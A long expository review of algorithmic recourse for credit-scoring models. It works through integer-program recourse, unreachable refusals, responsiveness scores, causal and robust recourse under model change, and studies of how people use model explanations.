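Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into a search problem. For an applicant with features x, a computer looks for the change a that solves

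minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

The action set A(x) contains the changes the applicant is permitted to make. It excludes changing her age, losing a doctorate, or going from five credit cards to half a card. For features such as income, someone has to choose limits, and Ustun and colleagues recommend generous ones so that recourse doesn't look impossible just because a limit was too tight.

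They solve the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each permitted change gets a switch v, which is 0 or 1, and a cost c calculated in advance:

minimise Σ c_jk v_jk, subject to Σ w_j a_jk v_jk ≥ shortfall, with at most one switch on for each feature j

Here a_jk is the kth permitted change to feature j, and w_j is that feature's coefficient. The loan applicant's shortfall is 0.4 points. Suppose she may raise her income by 2, 4 or 6, which adds 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 points, or cut her debts by 1 or 2, which adds 0.2 or 0.4. The solver picks the easiest combination that adds at least 0.4. If no combination is enough, the solver can prove it, which an ordinary counterfactual search can't do. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. To find more options, it runs again with a rule against changing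 the same set of features.

To compare how hard it is for different people to get approved, Ustun and colleagues score each action by the largest percentile change it requires in any one feature. Suppose an income of 30 is at the 35th percentile of all applicants and an income of 34 is at the 45th. Raising income from 30 to 34 then scores 0.10. If the lowest score among the actions that would get an applicant approved is 0.25, she can't get approved without moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles.

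This measure ignores how many features have to change. If an income of 32 is at the 40th percentile, and debts of 10 and 9 are at the 60th and 54th, then earning 32 and owing 9 scores only 0.06, although the applicant has to change two things instead of one. For advice to individuals, the paper uses a different measure, which adds up the changes and treats a rise from the 90th to the 95th percentile as harder than one from the 50th to the 55th.

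### Auditing a model before deployment

A lender can run this search for each person in a sample whom its model would refuse a loan. The results show what share of them have recourse and how difficult the necessary changes would be.

Ustun and colleagues first did this with records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several linear models with increasingly strong penalties on the size of the coefficients, a common way to make a model use fewer features. The penalty had little effect on accuracy. The models with weak penalties gave everyone recourse, but those with strong penalties left some people without any, and the median difficulty of the changes the rest had to make rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The simpler models had dropped features that people could change but still used one that nobody can change, a record of whether the person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest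 recording only recent defaults instead. All of these models are simple enough to read, so a readable model can still leave people without recourse.

In a second test, the researchers trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same data without anyone under 35. The omission imitates a real gap in lenders' records, where young adults are scarce because they often lack the credit history to get loans. The researchers set each model's threshold to approve 10% of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. A lender that bought the second model from a vendor could discover this higher cost by auditing the model on its own applicants.

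### Refusals that no permitted action can reverse

The lender's formula can approve anyone whose income is high enough. Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear model gives everyone recourse if its features can take any value and people can change at least one of them, although some people may need an income of a million. Once the values are limited, a single feature that can't be changed may be enough to leave someone without recourse.

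*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features: whether a person has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 people in the data with a yes for both, 15 repaid their loans, so the most accurate model rejects the whole group. Because neither feature can change back, nobody in the group can ever be approved by this model, including the 15 who would repay.

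To find applicants who have no way to reverse a refusal, Kothari and colleagues list each applicant's reachable set, which contains every version of her application that she could reach by permitted actions. They then run the model on each version. She has recourse if the model approves at least one of them. Otherwise, no permitted action can change the decision. The method works for any type of model, and a lender can reuse the same sets to test several models.

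An integer program builds the set by finding the smallest permitted change, adding a rule that excludes it, and repeating until no permitted changes are left. The sets grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method handles unrelated features separately and combines the results. It works only when each feature has a limited number of values, so the researchers first grouped amounts such as income into bands.

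The experiments used three credit datasets, with constraints that apply to everyone. For example, a person whose credit history grows by two years must also get two years older. The table shows the share of people refused credit who had no recourse.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German-Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
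| GiveMeSomeCredit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The true shares are probably higher, since most people also have limits of their own. On HELOC, the boosted trees and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could reduce the share by nine percentage points by choosing the boosted trees. But the random forest was by far the best choice on GiveMeSomeCredit, so a lender has to check its own models.

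Counterfactual tools can hide the problem by giving impossible advice. DiCE suggested changes to 57.3% of the people the boosted-tree model refused on the HELOC dataset, but 42.1% of all those refused got suggestions that broke at least one constraint. Only about 15% got advice they could follow, although 77.7% had recourse. DiCE can't enforce constraints that link several features. About 27% of people got suggestions that changed five or more features at once, which makes an impossible combination hard to spot.

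Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues point out that a content moderation system should have them, so that spammers can't get a post through with a small edit.

### Listing only the features that can help

Many US lenders explain refusals by listing the features with the largest attributions. In tests on lending data, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found that such lists can consist of what they call "reasons without recourse". In one example, a boosted model trained on GiveMeSomeCredit refused a person who could not change some of her top four features by SHAP value, such as age. Changing any one of the others alone, such as the share of her available credit that she was using, would not have led to approval. Changing either her monthly income or whether she had multiple credit lines could have got her approved, but neither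 feature was in the top four.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead:

μ_j = share of the permitted changes to feature j alone that lead to approval

In one worked example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for another loan. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for the number of loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always be enough, so the score for having a guarantor is 1. She can't change her age, so its score is 0.

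The refused applicant has an income of 30, debts of 10 and two years in her job. The next table gives her scores if only the whole numbers in the second column are allowed.

| Feature | Permitted values | Values that lead to approval | Responsiveness | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 to 40 | 34 to 40 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Debt | 0 to 9 | 0 to 8 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Years in job | 3 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

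The two measures rank her features in opposite orders because responsiveness depends on what would happen if she changed something, not on how she compares with the average applicant.

The scores also depend on the permitted ranges. If she could raise her income to as much as 60, the score for income would be 0.9 instead of 0.7. Every permitted change counts equally, so a high score doesn't mean the change is easy. Cheon and colleagues defend this equal weighting by pointing out that a list of features doesn't tell people how far to change them, so someone who picks a change at random has the best chance with the most responsive feature. A lender could avoid this problem by stating the required amounts.

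If every score is zero, either the refusal is fixed or the person has to change two or more features together. For joint changes, Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a warning to the explanation. For fixed refusals, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or regulators. Withholding it avoids false hope but also deprives the person of information that could reveal a mistake in her record. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a letter that lists the changes that lead to approval, tells the applicant how to appeal if she believes her record should already show them, and otherwise gives her a deadline for making them.

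### Changes that affect other features

The methods above mostly assume that one feature can change without affecting the others, apart from fixed rules such as the one linking age to credit history. Suppose the loan applicant reads that she needs an income of 34 and takes a new job that pays 4 more. Her years in the job fall to 0, so her score is 3.4 − 2.0 + 0 = 1.4. She has the income the letter specified but is further from approval than before. A raise of 4 from her old employer would have been enough, but in the new job she needs an income of 40, because 4.0 − 2.0 + 0 = 2.0.

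Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera addressed this problem in 2021 by treating actions as interventions in a structural causal model. In such a model, an equation computes each feature from its causes and from a personal term that stands for everything else about the individual. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, explain that an action replaces the equation for the feature that the person acts on and leaves the other equations alone. For a change of job, the equations could be

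income = u₁ + J × r

years in job = u₂ × (1 − J)

J is 1 if she changes jobs and 0 if she doesn't, and r is the raise that comes with the new job. The computer first uses her present record, where J is 0, to work out her personal terms, u₁ = 30 and u₂ = 2. It then sets J to 1 and recalculates the features. Her income becomes 30 + r and her years in the job become 0, so her score is 1.0 + 0.1 × r. She therefore needs r = 10.

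Effects on other features can also make recourse easier. Suppose that people with higher pay use some of it to reduce their debts, according to the equation

debt = u₃ − 0.5 × income

The applicant's debts of 10 and income of 30 give u₃ = 25. If her present employer raises her pay to 32, her debts fall to 25 − 16 = 9, and her score is 3.2 − 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.0. A raise of 2 is therefore enough, which is half the raise reported by the counterfactual search.

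### When nobody knows the causal model

A lender rarely has such equations. Its records may show that people with higher incomes have lower debts, but the lender cannot tell from these records whether higher income reduces debt or a third factor, such as education, causes both. In the second case, a raise to 32 would leave the applicant's debts at 10 and her score at 1.8, and the lender would refuse her again. Beretta notes that reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals requires increasingly strong assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly.

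If the lender knows which features affect which, it can estimate the equations from data. Budde and colleagues do this with a neural network, but for their real loan data they had to take the causal links from an earlier paper. If those links are wrong, the advice may be wrong too.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) write in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* that recovering the causal relations is not always feasible, so researchers have also used substitutes, such as how plausible the altered case is. The loan example shows the weakness of this substitute. An application with an income of 34, debts of 10 and two years in the job is plausible, but the applicant can't reach it by changing jobs.

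The lender could instead give cautious advice that names the action, such as "Get a raise to 34 from your present employer." That raise would be enough to reverse the decision whether or not higher pay reduces the applicant's debts.

Causal methods also tend to leave out time. A raise might take a year to reduce the applicant's debts, which is too late if she needs the loan this month. Beretta proposes including time in the cost of an action and argues that ignoring it can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

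### Unequal costs and personal limits

A model that doesn't use a group characteristic can still make recourse harder for one group than another. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German-Credit dataset without the gender feature, so a man and a woman with identical records got identical predictions. They then compared men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risks, and the difficulty of recourse still differed. This can happen because two people with the same score may have very different records, and so different changes open to them.

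Such comparisons assume that a given change is equally hard for everyone who starts from the same point. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that this assumption favours typical people. Ustun and colleagues treat debt as something people can change, but an American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down. Another suggested change is opening a savings account, which an undocumented immigrant may not be able to do. People also can't always combine changes that are each possible alone, such as working overtime to pay off debts and studying for a degree.

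Advice can harm people who can't follow it, because they may blame themselves. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could get a licence only by having risky surgery. They think panels of experts and affected people, not programmers alone, should decide which actions to count as possible.

Budde and colleagues would ask each applicant, before computing any advice, to mark the features she can't change and to rank or score the others by how hard they would be to change. The first become hard constraints, and the rankings or scores give soft constraints. They tested this on artificial loan data based on German-Credit, in which people could change at most four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They had no data on real people's limits, so they drew the changeable features at random.

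The table compares an exact method with a fast one, iCARMA. The exact method uses the true causal equations and returns only plausible results, meaning records at least as typical of the data as the person's current one. iCARMA uses a neural network and favors plausible results but doesn't require them.

| Features the person can change | Approved, exact method | Approved, fast method | Plausible, fast method |
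|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change two features, the exact method found a plausible route to approval for only about half of them. The fast method found a route for nearly all of them, but about half of its routes led to implausible records, which people may not be able to reach in practice. The average effort the advice required hardly changed as people's options shrank, but that average leaves out everyone who got no successful advice.

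Soft constraints reduced success less than hard ones did, but the methods still sometimes recommended changing the features that people found hardest to change. Budde and colleagues also found that accounting for personal limits can reveal differences between social groups in how hard and how plausible recourse is, which an audit based on universal limits would miss. They quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often and have the least time, energy and money to use it. Because the limits in the experiment were simulated, the results don't show how many real applicants would have no feasible way to reverse a decision. Better advice can't help applicants in that position, and the lender would have to change the model or its threshold.

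### How current methods compare

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 methods in Recourse Bench and found that none was best overall. The table shows results for five of them on a dataset of credit card customers, with a neural network as the model. Each test used up to 50 refused cases, and the time shown is the total for all the cases in a test.

| Method | Success rate | Features changed | Distance | Time in seconds |
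|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| ArgEnsemble | 100% | 6.4 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 349 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20 | 1.58 | 61 |

The method of Wachter and colleagues suggested by far the smallest changes but failed for three in ten people. CoGS usually changed only one feature, but by a larger amount. ROAR, which is meant to give advice that stays valid if the lender retrains its model, changed all 20 of the model's inputs. These appear to include sex and age group, which the benchmark lists as unchangeable.

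Results on simple models were a poor guide to results on complex ones. On the COMPAS data, the success rate of a method called LARR fell from 100% with a linear model to 0% with a neural network, and that of another, CFVAE, fell from 100% to 38%. A lender should therefore test a method on the type of model it uses.

The main comparison measures success, distance, the number of features changed, similarity to real records, and speed. A method could score well on all five while giving advice that few applicants could follow, because none of the measures accounts for how one change affects other features or what a particular person can do.

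## Whether the advice still holds when the person reapplies

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of 8 instead of 10. She sells her car, repays 2 within a few weeks, and reapplies with a score of 3.0 − 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.0. The lender refuses her again because it has meanwhile raised its threshold to 2.2, which she would have met by repaying 3.

Budde and colleagues point out that recourse methods assume a fixed model. But lenders retrain their models on newer records and correct mistakes in old ones. Lenders could protect applicants by recommending larger changes, but these are harder to make. The table measures distance as before, by dividing the change in debt by 4.

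| Debt repaid | New score | Distance | Rise in the threshold that still leaves her approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | None |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.75 | Up to 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.00 | Up to 0.4 |

### How often advice fails after retraining

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model on one dataset and computed advice for everyone it rejected. For this they used two methods described earlier, the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. They then trained a model of the same type on newer or corrected data and counted how many of the applications changed to follow the advice were rejected by the new model. The table shows the share of advice that failed.

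| Model | Bail data, 1978 to 1980: Ustun | Bail data: Wachter | German-Credit, original to corrected: Ustun | German-Credit: Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 98.3% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.1% | 0.7% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 23.7% |

Almost all the advice failed with the logistic regression models for bail, even though they were 94% and 95% accurate. Advice that took causal relations into account could also fail. On German-Credit, 96% of it failed with a random forest, but none failed with logistic regression.

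The likely reason for such extreme results is that the cheapest advice takes people only just past the threshold. If the threshold then rises slightly, nearly everyone fails, and if it falls, nobody does. Rawal and colleagues prove that cheaper advice is more likely to fail, and for linear models they derive a formula. If people who follow the advice end up past the threshold by an average of m points, with an exponential distribution, a rise of t points defeats a share of

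1 − e^(−t/m)

With an average margin of 0.1 points, a rise of 0.2 would defeat 86% of the advice.

In a third test, on school pupils, whenever a method found any advice, at least 30% of it failed. But the first model was trained on data from 129 pupils in Jordan and the second on data from 122 in Kuwait, so this test is weak evidence of what one school or lender would do over time.

### Planning for the worst change

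Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which looks for advice that would still work after the worst change within a chosen limit. It solves

minimise over x′ the maximum over δ of [ loss(f_{w+δ}(x′)) + λ × cost(x, x′) ]

Here w stands for the model's coefficients, δ for a permitted change to them, and x′ for the improved application. The loss is high if the changed model would reject x′. The computer finds the change that would raise the loss most for the current advice, adjusts the advice to work despite that change, and repeats both steps.

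Suppose each of the lender's three coefficients could move by up to 0.01. The worst case for the applicant is 0.09 for income, −0.21 for debt and 0.29 for years in the job. With debts of 8 she would score 2.70 − 1.68 + 0.58 = 1.6, the same as before she repaid anything. To be safe, she would have to repay about 3.9 instead of 2, bringing her debts down to about 6.1.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on corrected credit records, on small-business loans from different periods, and on pupils from two Portuguese schools. These are the results for logistic regression, with costs in standard deviations, added up over the features:

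| Data | Wachter: cost | Wachter: still valid | Ustun: cost | Ustun: still valid | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-Credit | 1.02 | 54% | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small-business loans | 3.57 | 31% | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Pupils | 8.37 | 29% | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

On German-Credit, ROAR's advice took about three times as much effort to follow as Wachter's. On the business loans, it took slightly less effort and was far more reliable, so the effort required depends partly on how well a method searches for advice. With a neural network on German-Credit, only 78% of ROAR's advice worked on the original network and 72% on the new one. On the other two datasets, 97% worked on the new network.

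ROAR can also give advice that is not the best available. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) presents an algorithm that provably finds the advice that does best in the worst case for logistic regression and similar models. The algorithm changes whichever feature helps most under the worst-case coefficients, and updates those coefficients whenever a feature's value changes sign. It took about a thousandth of a second per person, against one second for ROAR. The guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, because there the algorithm relies on a LIME surrogate, whose average fit on German-Credit was only 0.02.

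Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, argue that letting every coefficient move against the applicant at once is too pessimistic. They limit the total change instead. If the lender's coefficients could change by 0.01 in total, the worst case would put all of it on income, her largest number. She would then need debts of 6.5 and would repay 3.5 instead of 3.9. (They state their result for other limits too, such as one on the sum of squared changes. There the worst case spreads over several coefficients, which their proof overlooks.)

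Their results on small-business loans help to separate the price of robustness from the price of a poor search. "Price" here means the loss plus a tenth of the cost to the applicant, in the worst case:

| Method | Limit on the total change | Same limit on each coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Best-advice algorithms | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| ROAR | 1.25 | 2.10 |

The total change required is lower in the first column partly because it was limited there. The difference between the rows is more informative. Under the same limit, ROAR required about four times as much change, although its results varied a great deal.

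### Using a forecast of the lender's next model

A lender often has some idea of how its model will change. Kayastha and colleagues therefore let the search use a forecast that may be wrong, and minimise

β × R(x′) + (1 − β) × C(x′)

R is how much worse the advice's worst-case result is than the best possible worst-case result. C is how much worse the advice would do, if the forecast came true, than the best advice for that forecast. Suppose the lender expects a threshold of 2.2 but can't rule out 2.4. Trusting the forecast fully (β = 0) means telling the applicant to repay about 3, and ignoring it (β = 1) raises that to about 4.

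In the experiments, accepting a slightly worse worst-case result often brought a large improvement when the forecast was right. But the forecasts were the original model and artificially altered copies of it, and Kyaw and colleagues note that the method doesn't include a way to make forecasts. A lender that has already decided to tighten its lending next spring has a good forecast it could use.

### Following advice imprecisely

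People may also miss the target themselves. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who needs a raise of $500 and gets $499.95. Their method, PROBE, lets people choose how much risk of failure they will accept. For a linear model and normally distributed errors,

chance of failure = 1 − Φ( (planned score − threshold) / σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the score caused by these errors, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Anyone who aims exactly at the threshold fails half the time. If the applicant's final debts typically differ from her plan by 0.5, her score varies by 0.1, and she should plan as follows:

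| Accepted chance of failure | Planned repayment |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.64 |
| 1% | 3.16 |

On GiveMeSomeCredit with logistic regression, Wachter's advice required an average change of 0.49 and failed 45% of the time. PROBE's required 0.60 and failed 24% of the time, and ROAR's required 1.74 and never failed. Pawelczyk and colleagues say PROBE requires smaller changes and is more robust than ROAR, but their results for linear models support only the first claim. With a neural network, ROAR found advice that worked for 6% of people, and PROBE found it for everyone.

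PROBE's failure rates look high because the researchers set the acceptable risk at 35%. They also assumed errors of about a tenth of each feature's range, which is far larger than a five-cent shortfall in a raise. The applicant can avoid most of this risk by checking her balance before she reapplies, though she can't check next month's threshold.

### Similar people who need opposite advice

Researchers also call explanations "robust" if they change only slightly when the person's data change slightly. This seems fair, since similar people would get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can, for every model, both be robust in this sense and always point people towards a better decision.

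They call a method recourse sensitive if changing the features in the direction its attributions indicate leads to a good enough result whenever the user can reach one. One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person contrasts enough with the background. Suppose the person must be at least 30 shades lighter or darker than the background, and the user can change this difference by at most 40 shades.

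If the person in a picture is 20 shades darker than the background, the user has to darken them further, because making them 30 shades lighter than the background would take a change of 50. If the person is 20 shades lighter, the user has to lighten them. A series of pictures can connect these two, each differing only slightly from the next. Across the series, the advice goes from a negative number (darken) to a positive one (lighten). If it never jumps, it must be zero for some picture, which means changing nothing. The method fails for that picture, because a change of 30 or less would have fixed it.

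With more features, the same argument applies along a line between two such people. The theorem covers SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. It also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between the original and altered case is a direction. The nearest counterfactual always points the right way, so for some models its advice must change abruptly between nearly identical people. SmoothGrad avoids these jumps but, for some models, points some people the wrong way.

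The lender's formula does not have this problem, because in a linear model the same direction of change helps everybody. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving several options at once, such as "lighten or darken the person", so that similar users can get the same list. If a lender must give a single piece of advice, a jump in the advice between similar applicants seems the lesser fault. The applicants may find the difference odd, but both sets of instructions can work.

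### Limited places and the passage of time

Advice can also cause the lender's model to change if many people follow it. Suppose the lender can fund 100 loans a month and uses a threshold of 2.0 because about 100 applicants a month score above that. Then 50 refused applicants follow its advice and return with exactly 2.0. The lender now has 150 qualified applicants for 100 loans, and if it funds the applicants with the highest scores, all 50 who followed the advice are refused again.

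*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) cites research on robust recourse in this setting, called a binary allocation problem. A safety margin helps one applicant here but can't help them all. If all 50 aimed for 2.2, some would get loans by displacing people who had qualified before, and the lender would have to give more demanding advice next month. Kayastha and colleagues suggest that a lender could use the advice it has given to forecast its next model, though people may not follow that advice exactly.

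The passage of time can also help an applicant. If she repays 0.2 a month, she needs ten months to repay 2. But each month in her job also adds 0.025 points to her score, so she reaches the threshold of 2.0 after seven months, having repaid only 1.4. If the threshold rises by 0.02 a month, she needs nine months.

ROAR and the related methods use the same limit on model change whether the advice takes a week or three years to follow. A longer plan gives the lender more time to retrain the model, so the plan needs a larger margin, which makes it longer still. Beretta uses the causal links between features to estimate how long an action takes to have its effects, and finds that accounting for this time can greatly change which actions are feasible.

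### Better scores and better borrowers

A lender has less reason to welcome higher scores if the applicants are no more likely to repay. Suppose the applicant pays off 2 of her bank debt with money borrowed from her brother. Her form now lists debts of 8, but she still owes 10. König and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms. Taking cough drops can change the model's diagnosis without affecting the infection. Their methods recommend only changes that improve the real outcome.

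*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that recourse can increase a model's errors even when people do improve. The paper starts with a model that makes as few errors as possible, so it approves people who are at least 50% likely to repay. The paper's theorem covers advice that takes people exactly to that threshold. The table applies the theorem to 100 refused people who each have a 20% chance of repaying.

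| Situation | Loans repaid | Defaults | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets advice | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All follow it, but only their forms improve | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| All follow it and truly improve | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The 20 errors without advice are refusals of people who would have repaid, while the errors with advice are defaults. Even in the last row, errors rise from 20 to 50, because the advice moves people from a region where the model's predictions are fairly certain to the threshold, where they are no better than guesses. In experiments on simulated and real data, errors rose in a large majority of cases.

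Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its present form is not reliably beneficial. That is convincing for people who improve only their applications, but less so for those who improve their ability to repay. If a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it, the lender breaks even on the loans in the last row, just as it would by refusing everyone. Fifty people get a loan they can repay. The 50 who default may be worse off, which is a serious harm, but counting errors doesn't show whether it outweighs the benefit to those who repay. An error count also leaves out the ability to plan ahead, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider the main value of recourse.

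A safety margin can reduce the errors. If the advice took the same 100 people to a point where 85% of them would repay, there would be 15 errors, fewer than without advice. Fokkema and colleagues point out that existing methods for realistic or robust advice don't aim for this, so they would achieve it only by luck.

If a lender expects people to improve their applications without becoming more creditworthy, it can raise its threshold. Suppose people can add up to 0.4 points to their scores this way, and the lender moves the threshold from 2.0 to 2.4. Only people who would have been approved at 2.0 can reach 2.4, so the lender makes the same decisions as before, but people with scores between 2.0 and 2.4 now have to work for loans they would once have got immediately. But if people do become more creditworthy, a lender that plans for recourse can make fewer errors than it did without recourse.

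### Whether the lender should honour its advice

Rawal and colleagues think it is critical that a lender approve anyone who has fully followed its advice, both for that person's sake and for the lender's credibility. The case for approving the applicant who sold her car is strong, because she acted on the lender's advice and the lender alone decided to change the threshold.

The cost of such a promise depends on why the threshold rose. Suppose the lender breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, and a recession has raised the default rate at a score of 2.0 from 10% to 14%. If a default leaves the lender 5,000 worse off than a repaid loan, each loan it makes under the promise loses an average of 0.04 × 5,000 = 200. With 300 such loans a year, the promise costs 60,000. Without the promise, each of the 300 applicants would have to repay another 1,000, or 300,000 in all, and would learn this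 only after being refused again.

A lender can deal with the risk that its model will change before an applicant reapplies by adding a safety margin to its advice or by promising to honor the advice. A safety margin requires every applicant to do more, even though the model may never change. If the lender makes a promise instead, it bears a cost only when the model does change, and it can spread that cost over all its loans. It would also have a reason to think about its next model before giving advice.

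An unlimited promise to approve everyone who follows the advice would be unwise. The lender would have to approve people who had only moved their debts to places the application form doesn't ask about, and people who could no longer repay because of a recession. A lender with money for 100 loans also can't promise one to 150 people. It could limit the promise to named actions that make repayment more likely, such as paying off a debt from income, and to a fixed period, such as six months. It could also set aside some of its loans for people who follow its advice.

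A lender that won't promise anything can at least tell applicants how reliable its advice has been. It can run the improved applications described in last year's letters through this year's model and count the approvals. If only 54% pass, as with Wachter's advice on the corrected German-Credit data, applicants should know that before they make a major change, such as selling a car, to follow the advice.

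## What people do with explanations

Accurate information helps people only if they read it correctly and act on it, whether they are applicants getting advice or loan officers seeing attributions next to a score. Experiments have found that explanations, on average, do little to improve the accuracy of people who already see a model's prediction. People catch errors most reliably when they can compare the model's inputs with something they already know.

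### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, and five with SHAP charts of boosted trees. The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38, but only four participants identified the problem. One saw the jump, wasn't sure of the reason, and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

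Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they didn't find the explanations significantly less reasonable or the model less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a high rating for deployment. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. Similarly, the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed chose methods by reputation.

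Participants read the charts of the readable model more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, but participants over-trusted both tools.

### Who sees explanations in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 of them were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so seem to be the group that Newman's article for Brookings described. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers, three served experts such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people whom the models scored. Even the one deployment of counterfactuals, for a model concerning access to Medicare, was for engineers.

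Organisations treated the judgement of their own experts as the standard for a good explanation. If an explanation conflicted with that judgement, engineers investigated it, and some organisations had an expert review explanations before users saw them. Such a review can catch a faulty model, but it selects explanations that seem plausible to the expert, whether or not they accurately reflect how the model works.

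The interviews are several years old. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so other companies may behave differently.

### Accuracy with and without an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies in which people made decisions that had right and wrong answers. The table gives differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much participants vary.

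| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against no help | 0.52 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 |
| Same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Same, only studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| Same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The first comparison, with about 4,600 participants, measures the combined benefit of the prediction and the explanation. The second, with about 7,700, measures the benefit of the explanation alone. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations raise it by 0.9 points on average. In the studies with a low risk of bias, they raise it by 0.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

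*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports results for 35 neurosurgeons that fit this pattern. Their accuracy in reading 25 brain scans was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and a saliency map. The last increase was not significant and may partly reflect practice, since the surgeons worked under the three conditions in sequence.

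The type of explanation made no significant difference in Haag's analysis. Compared with a prediction alone, attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. Individual experiments sometimes favour one type. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research in which only examples improved non-experts' accuracy, on both tables and text. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which examples made people rely more on predictions, including wrong ones, without significantly improving their decisions. It also mentions an experiment in which explanations did no better than showing how confident the model was.

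Haag left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the analysis can't show whether people learn from explanations and make better decisions later. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should pay more attention to such learning.

### Agreeing with wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested for it on three datasets, using a model about as accurate as the participants. People working with the model did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong.

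According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only where the model alone was better than both the person and the team. This can happen if, for example, a model gives a loan officer the right advice on 90 of 100 applications and explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
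|---|---|---|
| Right advice that she accepts | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong advice that she rejects | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
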